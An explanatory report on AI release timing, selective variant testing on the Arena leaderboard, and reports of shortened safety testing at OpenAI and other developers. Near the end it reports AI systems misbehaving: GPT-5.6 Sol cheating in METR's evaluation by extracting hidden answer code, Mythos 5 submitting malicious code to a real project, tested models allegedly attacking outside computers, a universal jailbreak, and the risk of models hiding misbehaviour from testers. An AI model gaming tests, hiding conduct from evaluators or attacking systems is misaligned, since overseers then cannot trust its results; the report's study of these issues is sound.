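The releases GovAI studied show that companies sometimes accept long delays for reasons unrelated to rank. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. GovAI used public sources to judge the reasons for 68 delays and non-releases. It attributed 56 mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes such as limited computing power, language support or products that were not ready.

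Anthropic made the Claude 3 Opus web app available in the EU 71 days after its American launch, at a time when the model ranked first on Epoch AI's index. The delay kept consumers in a large market from using the app, but it did not affect the model's rank, which depended on its test scores. A company that cares about leaderboard rank therefore has less reason to hurry a regional launch than one that wants customers everywhere.

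These figures do not measure how often regulation affects a model's first launch. GovAI compares release dates between markets, so a problem that delays a model by a month in every market does not appear. Safety testing and shortages of computing power are likely to cause delays of that kind, so the nine non-regulatory cases understate how much such factors affect release dates overall.

### The missing date

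The main thing missing from all these records is the date a model was ready, meaning the developer had finished its planned tuning, tests and safeguards. Suppose a company launches on 15 March, the day after a rival. If the model was ready on 1 March, the company held it for two weeks, perhaps to wait for the rival's move, but skipped no tests. If the company had planned to finish on 29 March, it cut two weeks of work. The public record would be the same in both cases.

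Release dates also cause problems for researchers who measure the pace of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a warning threshold for sudden acceleration in a company's models and recommends dating each model, where possible, from the end of training instead of from release. End-of-training dates would also help in studying ranking incentives, although a model still needs tests and safeguards after training ends.

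The release date can be ambiguous. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when a developer announces a model, when people can use it online, when they can download it, and when particular groups start using it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered it online the same day, but the downloadable version followed 11 days later. Someone testing whether launches fall within a day of each other could get different answers depending on which date they used. All four dates come after the decision to release, so they cannot show how long the model had been ready.

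Developers could provide some of the missing information by including the dates of the final snapshot and each major test in their system cards. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview already gives the date wide staff use began. Researchers could then compare the time from final snapshot to launch when a rival had just released a model and when none had. A consistently shorter interval after rivals' launches would suggest rushing, while a longer one ending just after a rival's launch would suggest the company had been waiting. The comparison could miss some rushing, because a developer under pressure can also stop tuning early, which moves up the final snapshot.

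## Selective submission to Arena

Release dates also don't show how many versions of a model a developer tried before launching one. Outsiders can see some of this on Arena, where developers can enter unreleased models under code names, watch the votes come in, and then decide which version to release. Arena publishes only the released version's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these private variants and measure how much they helped.

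Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at the AI developer Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere enters its own models on Arena, so it gains if people trust its larger rivals' scores less. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and say they began the work after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few contests. Their interpretations call for some caution, but others can check their count because they list every code name they found.

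### Counting the private variants

The audit draws on about 2 million contests and covers 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena removes private variants from the data it shares, so none appear in those contests. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a script that visited Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked both models in each contest to identify themselves. The audit's evidence on private variants comes from the 5,864 contests the script recorded. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

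The script found 27 unreleased models that appeared to be Meta's, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta's models were online shortly before the company launched Llama 4 in April 2025. A smaller crawl of Arena's leaderboard for models that read images found 16 more from Meta, bringing its total to 43. None appeared to be from Anthropic, which released Claude 3.7 Sonnet during those months, so the practice may not have been universal.

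A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. One variant, code-named kronus, identified Meta as its maker 73 times, but seven variants called "unicorn-engine" did so only 18 times in total. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each request on to another company's model, wrongly answered that they were ChatGPT. Anyone can build on the Llama models that Meta publishes, so a few of the 27 variants might belong to someone else. The count could also be too low, because models under 14 other code names never identified their maker and the script may have missed variants that appeared rarely.

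Arena, then called LMArena, answered the audit in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It disputed many of the findings but not the count of Meta's variants. It denied favouritism, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, though some of the nine were submitted for the audit itself.

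Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never used private testing before then, and they found no academic group doing so. They learned only in November 2024, when they questioned Arena's organisers, that some companies were testing several variants. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Both accounts can be true, because a policy can allow testing before release without making clear to a small laboratory that it may enter ten versions and drop nine. Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. This promise suggests the earlier wording was unclear, but it does not prove that Arena turned anyone away.

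Private variants may also explain some quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and a newer Google model on 21 November. Singh and colleagues infer that Google was testing several versions at once. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google might have been publishing regular updates. But a developer with several tested versions could respond to a rival's launch within a day without having rushed any of them.

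### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters the same model twice under two names. The copies are equally good, but their scores differ by chance because different people vote on them. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the two averages about 11 points. A developer that publishes only the higher score gains half that gap on average, about 6 points, without improving the model.

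Submitting more copies of a model raises its expected top score by chance alone. The highest of ten independent errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top score among ten identical versions overstates the model's strength by about 15 points on average. Hays and colleagues also study the resulting temptation to enter duplicates.

In practice the versions differ, because developers vary the training data and the tuning. Some of the winner's lead is then real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores and σ that of the errors. If both follow a normal distribution, the best measured score exceeds the average version's true score by

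m × √(τ² + σ²),

where m is 1.54 for ten versions. The real share of that lead is τ² / (τ² + σ²), and the rest is luck. With τ at 20 points and σ at 10, four-fifths of the lead is real:

| Versions tested | Identical versions: luck | Different versions: real gain | Different versions: luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 28 points | 7 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 36 points | 9 points |
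| 50 | 22 points | 40 points | 10 points |

Luck matters less when the versions differ more, because the top-scoring version is then usually one that voters actually prefer. Customers may not share that preference, since voters are known to favor long, heavily formatted answers.

Fifteen points is about twice the gap between first and second place on the text leaderboard in November 2026, although a model with a 15-point lead over a rival would win only 52% of their contests. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that dropping 0.003% of the votes, or 30 in a million, can change which model ranks first.

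### How large the gain was in practice

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that reads images, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered releasing. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

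Singh and colleagues argue that a developer could keep the identical copy that scored 1069 and discard the one that scored 1052. Arena objected, correctly, that the copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are no evidence of a difference in quality. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, and if those are 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But Singh and colleagues never suggested that the copies differed in quality, and a developer can still choose the higher score when the margins overlap.

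Chance alone would produce a 38-point gap between the two different versions only about 3% of the time, so they probably differed in how well they pleased voters. But a single pair is too little evidence to show how much developers' variants usually differ, which mostly determines the size of the advantage.

The sharpest dispute was over a simulated graph of how the best score rises with the number of variants. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes an early version in which 20 variants brought a gain of 100 points. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the width of the bell curves used to draw the graph, so the result reflected that choice rather than anything about Arena. The published paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary but about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

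A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points. The paper's appendix gives an error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, so nearly all of the 100 points would have to come from real differences between the variants. The audit doesn't show that developers' variants differ by that much. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of 27 points, which the test with Aya-Vision-32B makes more plausible.

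Arena almost agrees with Singh and colleagues about the effect of luck alone. Arena simulated 50 identical entries using its own voting data and found a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact average for 50 independent errors of that size is about 14. These figures support both Arena's claim that luck adds far less than 100 points and Singh and colleagues' claim that it adds something.

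Arena also argues that the error vanishes as new visitors vote, but this happens gradually. If Arena keeps the 3,000 votes from private testing and adds 3,000 new ones, half of the overstatement remains. Arena says it had been announcing a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. A launch-day score could therefore come entirely from the votes the developer had used to choose that version. With 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would be overstated by 15 to 16 points, just when journalists were writing about its rank. Arena has since said it would label some of these scores provisional.

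Arena's last defence is that a benchmark should help developers find their best version. Arena told critics that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", according to the technology site The Decoder. This argument is reasonable for one company choosing among its own versions, but the testing makes comparisons between companies less fair. In the table's example, a developer that tries 27 versions ends up 36 points ahead of an equally able rival that picks one at random, and fresh votes will not remove that lead. A rival with good internal tests would trail by less, because it could also avoid its weaker versions.

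Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, which stops companies from simply reporting their highest score. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a company can look at all the scores and then release the model that scored highest. He wanted Arena to show how many variants each developer had tried and how they scored. Singh and colleagues ask for much the same in one of their five recommendations.

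### Votes as training data

Private variants give developers data as well as scores. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every request visitors send to that model, and it receives more requests when it submits more variants. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers must rely on public data or ask Arena for data from 20% of the contests involving their models.

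The audit estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose share is 8.9% in the audit's current version. Downloadable models with licence restrictions, such as Llama, received another 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

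Some models also appeared far more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 was in 34 of the 100 contests that the script sampled. No model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was ever in more than about 3% of a day's sample. These figures are each developer's daily high from small samples, so luck inflates them, but it could not produce a tenfold gap. Arena says it deliberately shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. That reason is plausible, but the practice still gives the leading companies more data.

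To test how much such data might help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Each copy had the same amount of training, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. An AI judge, GPT-4o, then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
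|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard but slightly lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. This fits the idea that the model had learned Arena's style of request rather than become more capable in general. Requests on Arena also repeat, with 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 reappearing word for word in January.

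Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment cannot show a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of one trained on similar questions. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model trained on real conversations from another source. Perhaps any large collection of everyday requests would have helped a model that had previously trained on less varied material.

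The result makes it likely that Arena data helps a developer do well on Arena, but does not show how much. It also does not show that Google or OpenAI trained on the data they received. Singh and colleagues think they probably did, because a high rank is valuable, but offer no direct evidence.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. Near the top of its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company said that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and testers soon noticed that it behaved differently from the one on Arena.

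The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) covers the next week of the dispute. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matchups with other models, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When Arena applied its style correction, which was not yet the default, the model fell from second to fifth. Arena also added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

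A thirty-place gap may exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models had almost the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 on Epoch's own index at the time of release, which is respectable but well short of second.

Meta said that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat, according to *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* by the German news site heise online. The site adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Arena responded that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to please voters. Meta had disclosed beside the score that the version was experimental, but a reader could easily have missed those words, and Meta did not tell customers in the announcement that they would be getting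 a different version.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality on outside services that were still setting the models up, since Meta had "dropped the models as soon as they were ready". This might explain why Maverick worked better on one service than on another, but not the gap on Arena, where the two entries were different models. His remark and the weekend launch suggest that Meta was in a hurry, but they do not show whether it was trying to beat a rival.

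A more damaging account came in January 2026 from Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying in the interview that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also starting a rival company and thought this kind of model was a dead end. His statement supports the view that insiders saw the scores as misleading, but it is not a first-hand account of how the team chose them.

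Meta went further than selecting the best of several variants, because the version of Maverick ranked on Arena was a different model from the one it released. When a company tests 27 versions and releases the winner, customers get the model that earned the score, even if luck raised the score a little. New votes on the ranked version of Maverick could never have corrected customers' impression of the released model.

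The case is also unusually informative about motive, because customers could not download the version that pleased Arena's voters, so Meta gained from it mainly through its rank. The decision to submit that version is hard to explain unless someone at Meta valued a high place on the leaderboard. A wish to be first with a new ability explains very little of the decision. Meta may still have valued the rank for commercial reasons, since a prominent score could attract customers to the version they could download.

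### Other benchmarks

LeCun's criticism extended beyond Arena. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Suppose one version scores 70 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 in coding and 70 in mathematics. A company that reports the better score for each subject can advertise genuine scores of 70 in both, even though customers can't get a single model that achieves them.

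Selective reporting of benchmarks that developers run themselves would be harder to detect than private testing on Arena. Arena's staff know how many variants a company has entered, and outsiders can find some by asking the models who they are. When a developer runs a benchmark on its own computers, only the developer knows how many versions it tried and how many times it ran each one. As on Arena, publishing only the best result inflates the score. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, publishing the best of ten adds about 1.5 points on average.

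A developer can also choose which scoring rules to use. After the Llama 4 launch, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", which it had previously marked wrong. The smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on its index, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. This was a legitimate correction, made openly by an outside firm, but a developer that tried both scoring methods in private could have gained seven points for Scout by publishing the better result.

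### What the variants leave unknown about safety testing

The audit covers code names, votes and scores, but not safety tests. Meta's announcement describes its safety work in general terms, including filtered training data and an automated system that attacks the model over several turns of conversation. It gives no dates for these tests and does not mention the variants on Arena. The number of variants, 27, therefore does not show how thorough Meta's safety testing was.

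Collecting votes need not take time away from safety work, because Arena's visitors judge the models for free while a company's testers can continue their own work. Building the variants takes engineers' time and computing power, but a developer would make many of them anyway to find the best way to tune its model.

The order of the work may matter more. Slow tests, such as trials with human participants, have to be run on a particular version of the model. If a company waits for Arena's votes before choosing that version, and the votes arrive ten days before launch, it has only ten days to run trials on the final model. It could test an earlier version instead. That may be safe when testing for dangerous knowledge, which versions built on the same pretraining probably share. It is riskier when testing for behaviour that tuning can easily change, such as flattering users or agreeing to harmful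 requests.

Private testing also lets the public use a model before its official release. Thousands of people may have talked to Meta's variants in early 2025 without knowing what they were. Singh and colleagues don't report which safety checks the variants had passed before Arena's visitors could use them, and neither does Meta's announcement.

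## Reports of shortened safety testing

Release dates and rankings do not show how long a developer spent on safety tests, so most of what outsiders know comes from employees and outside testers, who usually spoke to journalists anonymously. These people saw the work first-hand, but few of them chose the launch dates, and people unhappy about a launch are more likely to talk. Almost all the published accounts concern OpenAI, perhaps because so many people have left it. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned within six months. The lack of similar stories about other companies is weak evidence that they test more thoroughly.

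### GPT-4o and o1 in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed a set of safety tests into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressure to hurry so the company could meet the launch date its leaders had set. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

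GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which addresses catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A representative of the team responsible, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He said this was enough time but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". Because he was defending the company's work, his confirmation is stronger evidence than the complaints.

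He also described preparations that the number of testing days doesn't reflect. In April he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed in the weeks before launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have limited time. The fallback version made the short schedule safer, but the warning is less reassuring because advisers who get results just before a launch have little chance to ask for more tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

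Sources told Kahn and colleagues that testing lasted nine days, with working days of more than 20 hours. One source said safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time said the date could not change. The staff had not finished or verified every test by launch day, although their preliminary assessment was that the model was safe.

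These sources also said that OpenAI's motive was to draw attention away from the new AI features Google was due to present at its developer conference on 14 May, and to stop people concluding that Google was pulling ahead. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

One source said that after GPT-4o launched, a safety researcher found it might pose a "high" risk for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium" and had promised not to release any model rated high. The company said the later tests had a methodological flaw. If the researcher was right, longer testing might have stopped the launch, but outsiders can't judge this without seeing the later results.

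The widely reported week of testing for GPT-4o was only part of the model's safety testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on successive versions from early March to late June 2024. They had about ten weeks before the launch, though the model was still changing during that time. Comparing six months for GPT-4 with one week for GPT-4o therefore compares a whole testing programme with part of another.

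OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that many of the teams under Murati thought it was not ready, but that the chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed for a quick release. One source said Altman wanted to prove to potential investors that OpenAI's models were still more capable than its competitors'. The team that tunes models to be more helpful and safer was still refining o1 weeks after its launch, although OpenAI normally finishes this step before release. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations".

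### What the lawsuits have added

Several lawsuits repeat the story of GPT-4o's launch. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They attribute this to "reports", and their quotations match the Washington Post's article, but that article does not mention months of planned tests. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), in a case about another suicide, also relies on newspapers for its account of the testing. Florida's suit of June 2026 makes the same claims, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Because the three complaints draw on the same few articles, they do not independently confirm the story.

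Some of the evidence cited about GPT-4o was also originally about other models. The Carrier complaint attributes the words "reckless" and "recipe for disaster" to a tester describing GPT-4o, but the tester was talking about o3, which OpenAI was preparing eleven months later. The complaint's claim that Altman "infuriated" the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, by rushing launches rests on a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o. The Raine family quote William Saunders, a former engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, before GPT-4o's release.

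All three suits allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Neither the Raine nor the Carrier complaint cites a source for this. Kahn and colleagues report that Murati refused the request, though she may have been passing on Altman's decision. According to Gizmodo, the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the family expected to give a jury evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release. Internal messages showing such objections would add evidence that the press reports lack.

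There is sworn testimony about other decisions. In a deposition for Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Murati said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) does not identify the model. According to the Carrier complaint, Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without the safety board's review. This testimony supports the claim that OpenAI sometimes bypassed its own checks, but it doesn't show how long any test lasted. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge had told lawyers that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so the court had little reason to examine test schedules.

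The suits also connect the short tests to the deaths, but this link is weak. The week of testing in May 2024 was for catastrophic risks, so a second week of the same tests would probably not have shown how the model treats a suicidal person over months of conversation. The Carrier complaint itself describes ChatGPT's replies as appropriate throughout 2024 and attributes the change to later updates. Testing before the launch could not have covered those updates, because OpenAI had not yet made them.

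In its November 2026 lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development before safety. Its main charge is that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a poorly secured environment, and that the models attacked other companies' computers from there. Longer testing under those conditions could have done more harm.

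### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Two years earlier, testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4. One person who worked on GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

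That detail is the report's best argument for long tests, since a one-week test would have missed those capabilities. It may apply less to later models, because GPT-4's testers were exploring a new kind of system and later testers could start with the dangers already found.

Two other criticisms in the report had little to do with how long testing took. The first was about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data. Testers do this to find out how much the model could help a determined criminal. OpenAI had promised such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biology result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. This is a more serious charge than a short schedule, because a company can still learn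 something from a test it runs quickly.

The second criticism was that OpenAI tested snapshots of models it was still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models. Its *o3-mini System Card* lists a "near-final" snapshot among the versions tested and warns that the released model's exact results may vary.

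In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a substantial gap between the abilities of the early Claude Mythos Preview it first tested and those of the final version, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Anthropic made that model, so the case does not contradict what OpenAI said about its own snapshots, but it does show why outsiders should want to see the comparison.

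OpenAI's main defence was that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that it follows best practices and documents its methods, and that no standard requires tests like fine-tuning. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not dispute in any of these replies that testers had less time.

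Summaries of the report tended to omit its qualifications. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said testing time had fallen from months to "just days". EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* calculates a cut of more than 95% by comparing o3's "less than 1 week" with GPT-4's six months. But the research group METR had more than two weeks to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Some testers may well have had only days, but no single percentage applies to all of them.

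The Decoder attributed OpenAI's hurry to rivalry in general, as the company tried to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, Musk's AI company. One source gave a slightly different reason, saying that "there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Customer demand might also make a company with no rivals hurry.

### Late system cards

Outsiders can prove that a system card is late much more easily than that a test was short. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and on 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the company had still not published the model's card. Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A Google spokesperson responded that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including development and assurance evaluations. Google published a card later that month.

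xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model's card in August, about six weeks later. In 2026 Musk admitted in court that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. GPT-4o's card was late too. It describes red teaming up to late June 2024, so OpenAI must have completed it at least six weeks after the launch.

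A company that publishes a model card late may have finished its tests before release and been slow to write them up, as Google's answer implies, or it may have released the model while tests were still running. The date of each test would show which happened. Until the card appears, customers have to decide whether to use the model without having seen its test results, although its place on the leaderboards is already public. Arena's visitors can vote on a model that has no card, so publishing one late doesn't hurt a developer's ranking.

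### How long outside testers had

Some outside testers state how long they had to test a model, and system cards sometimes give the dates. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these statements with the help of an AI model, checked some by hand, and advises readers to consult the originals. The table uses the entries up to GPT-5.5 and includes Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

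| Model | Launch | Tester | Period stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from August 2022; length of access not given |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier snapshot |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
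| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release |

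Outside testers' time with models has both grown and shrunk since GPT-4. METR's time with OpenAI's main models grew from about a week to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, a period that includes the Financial Times report. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days to 3 working days over the following winter. Comparing one tester's time across models is more reliable than comparing different testers, because they do different work. These figures also leave out every model for which nobody published the length of testing.

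Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations, and most of these periods were shorter. GPT-5 came closest to that standard. METR received its first snapshot of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the launch, but delivered preliminary results on 1 August, before the 20 days were over.

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a lack of time can keep a tester from giving a formal assessment. Apollo received a first snapshot on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, so readers know that an assessment is missing, which they could not have learned from the length of the testing period alone.

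The newest entries include less information about how long testing lasted. METR (2026) describes in detail what OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model and its raw written reasoning, but doesn't say how long it had access. Anthropic devotes one sentence to METR's findings in the summary of its June 2026 card, and that sentence doesn't give a duration either.

Speed probably had little to do with why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. When AISI tested the previous version, Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, and Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* still asks why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently, since AISI could test Mythos 5 even when Anthropic restricted it to selected American organisations.

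### Why days are a poor measure

Automated tests can run in parallel. A test with 600 tasks, each attempted ten times at four hours per attempt, would take 24,000 hours of work. Running 50 copies of the model at once would finish it in 20 days, and running 1,000 would finish it in one day with equally informative results. OpenAI's defence against the Financial Times report is therefore reasonable for tests of this kind, but not for trials with human participants.

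The chance of finding a rare failure depends mostly on how many conversations testers run, not on how long testing takes. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. With 30,000 conversations, the chance is 95%.

A count of calendar days also doesn't measure how hard people worked. Nine 20-hour days total 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. But exhausted staff make more mistakes, so GPT-4o's testers did not get the equivalent of an extra month.

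Sometimes a short test finds a vulnerability, but the fix is not properly tested before release. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. One day of testing the finished safeguards might have been more useful than another week of testing the earlier version.

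METR's main difficulty in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model often cheated, which more time would not have solved. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

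METR also warned that a model might learn to hide its misbehaviour from testers, and that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR's contract allowed OpenAI to review and approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A more useful record would describe the testing done on the version that customers received. For automated tests, it would give the number of tasks, the attempts at each and the computing budget. AISI found in June 2026 that models' scores change with that budget, according to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*. For human tests, it would give the hours of expert work. It would also list the planned tests that the company dropped and state how long decision-makers had the results before they approved the launch.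 If a developer cut its schedule from a month to a week without weakening its testing, it could use this record to show that.

### Cases where testing grew

METR's longer access to OpenAI's models during 2025 is one sign that pressure to release quickly does not always shorten safety testing. OpenAI had promised more time after GPT-4o, and the extra weeks fit that promise, but they could also reflect METR's own requests or the models' growing ability.

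Some outside testing is no longer tied to model launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, a schedule that did not depend on any product's launch date. This gives companies less reason to rush the testing, but it also means they have no launch to withhold if the results are bad.

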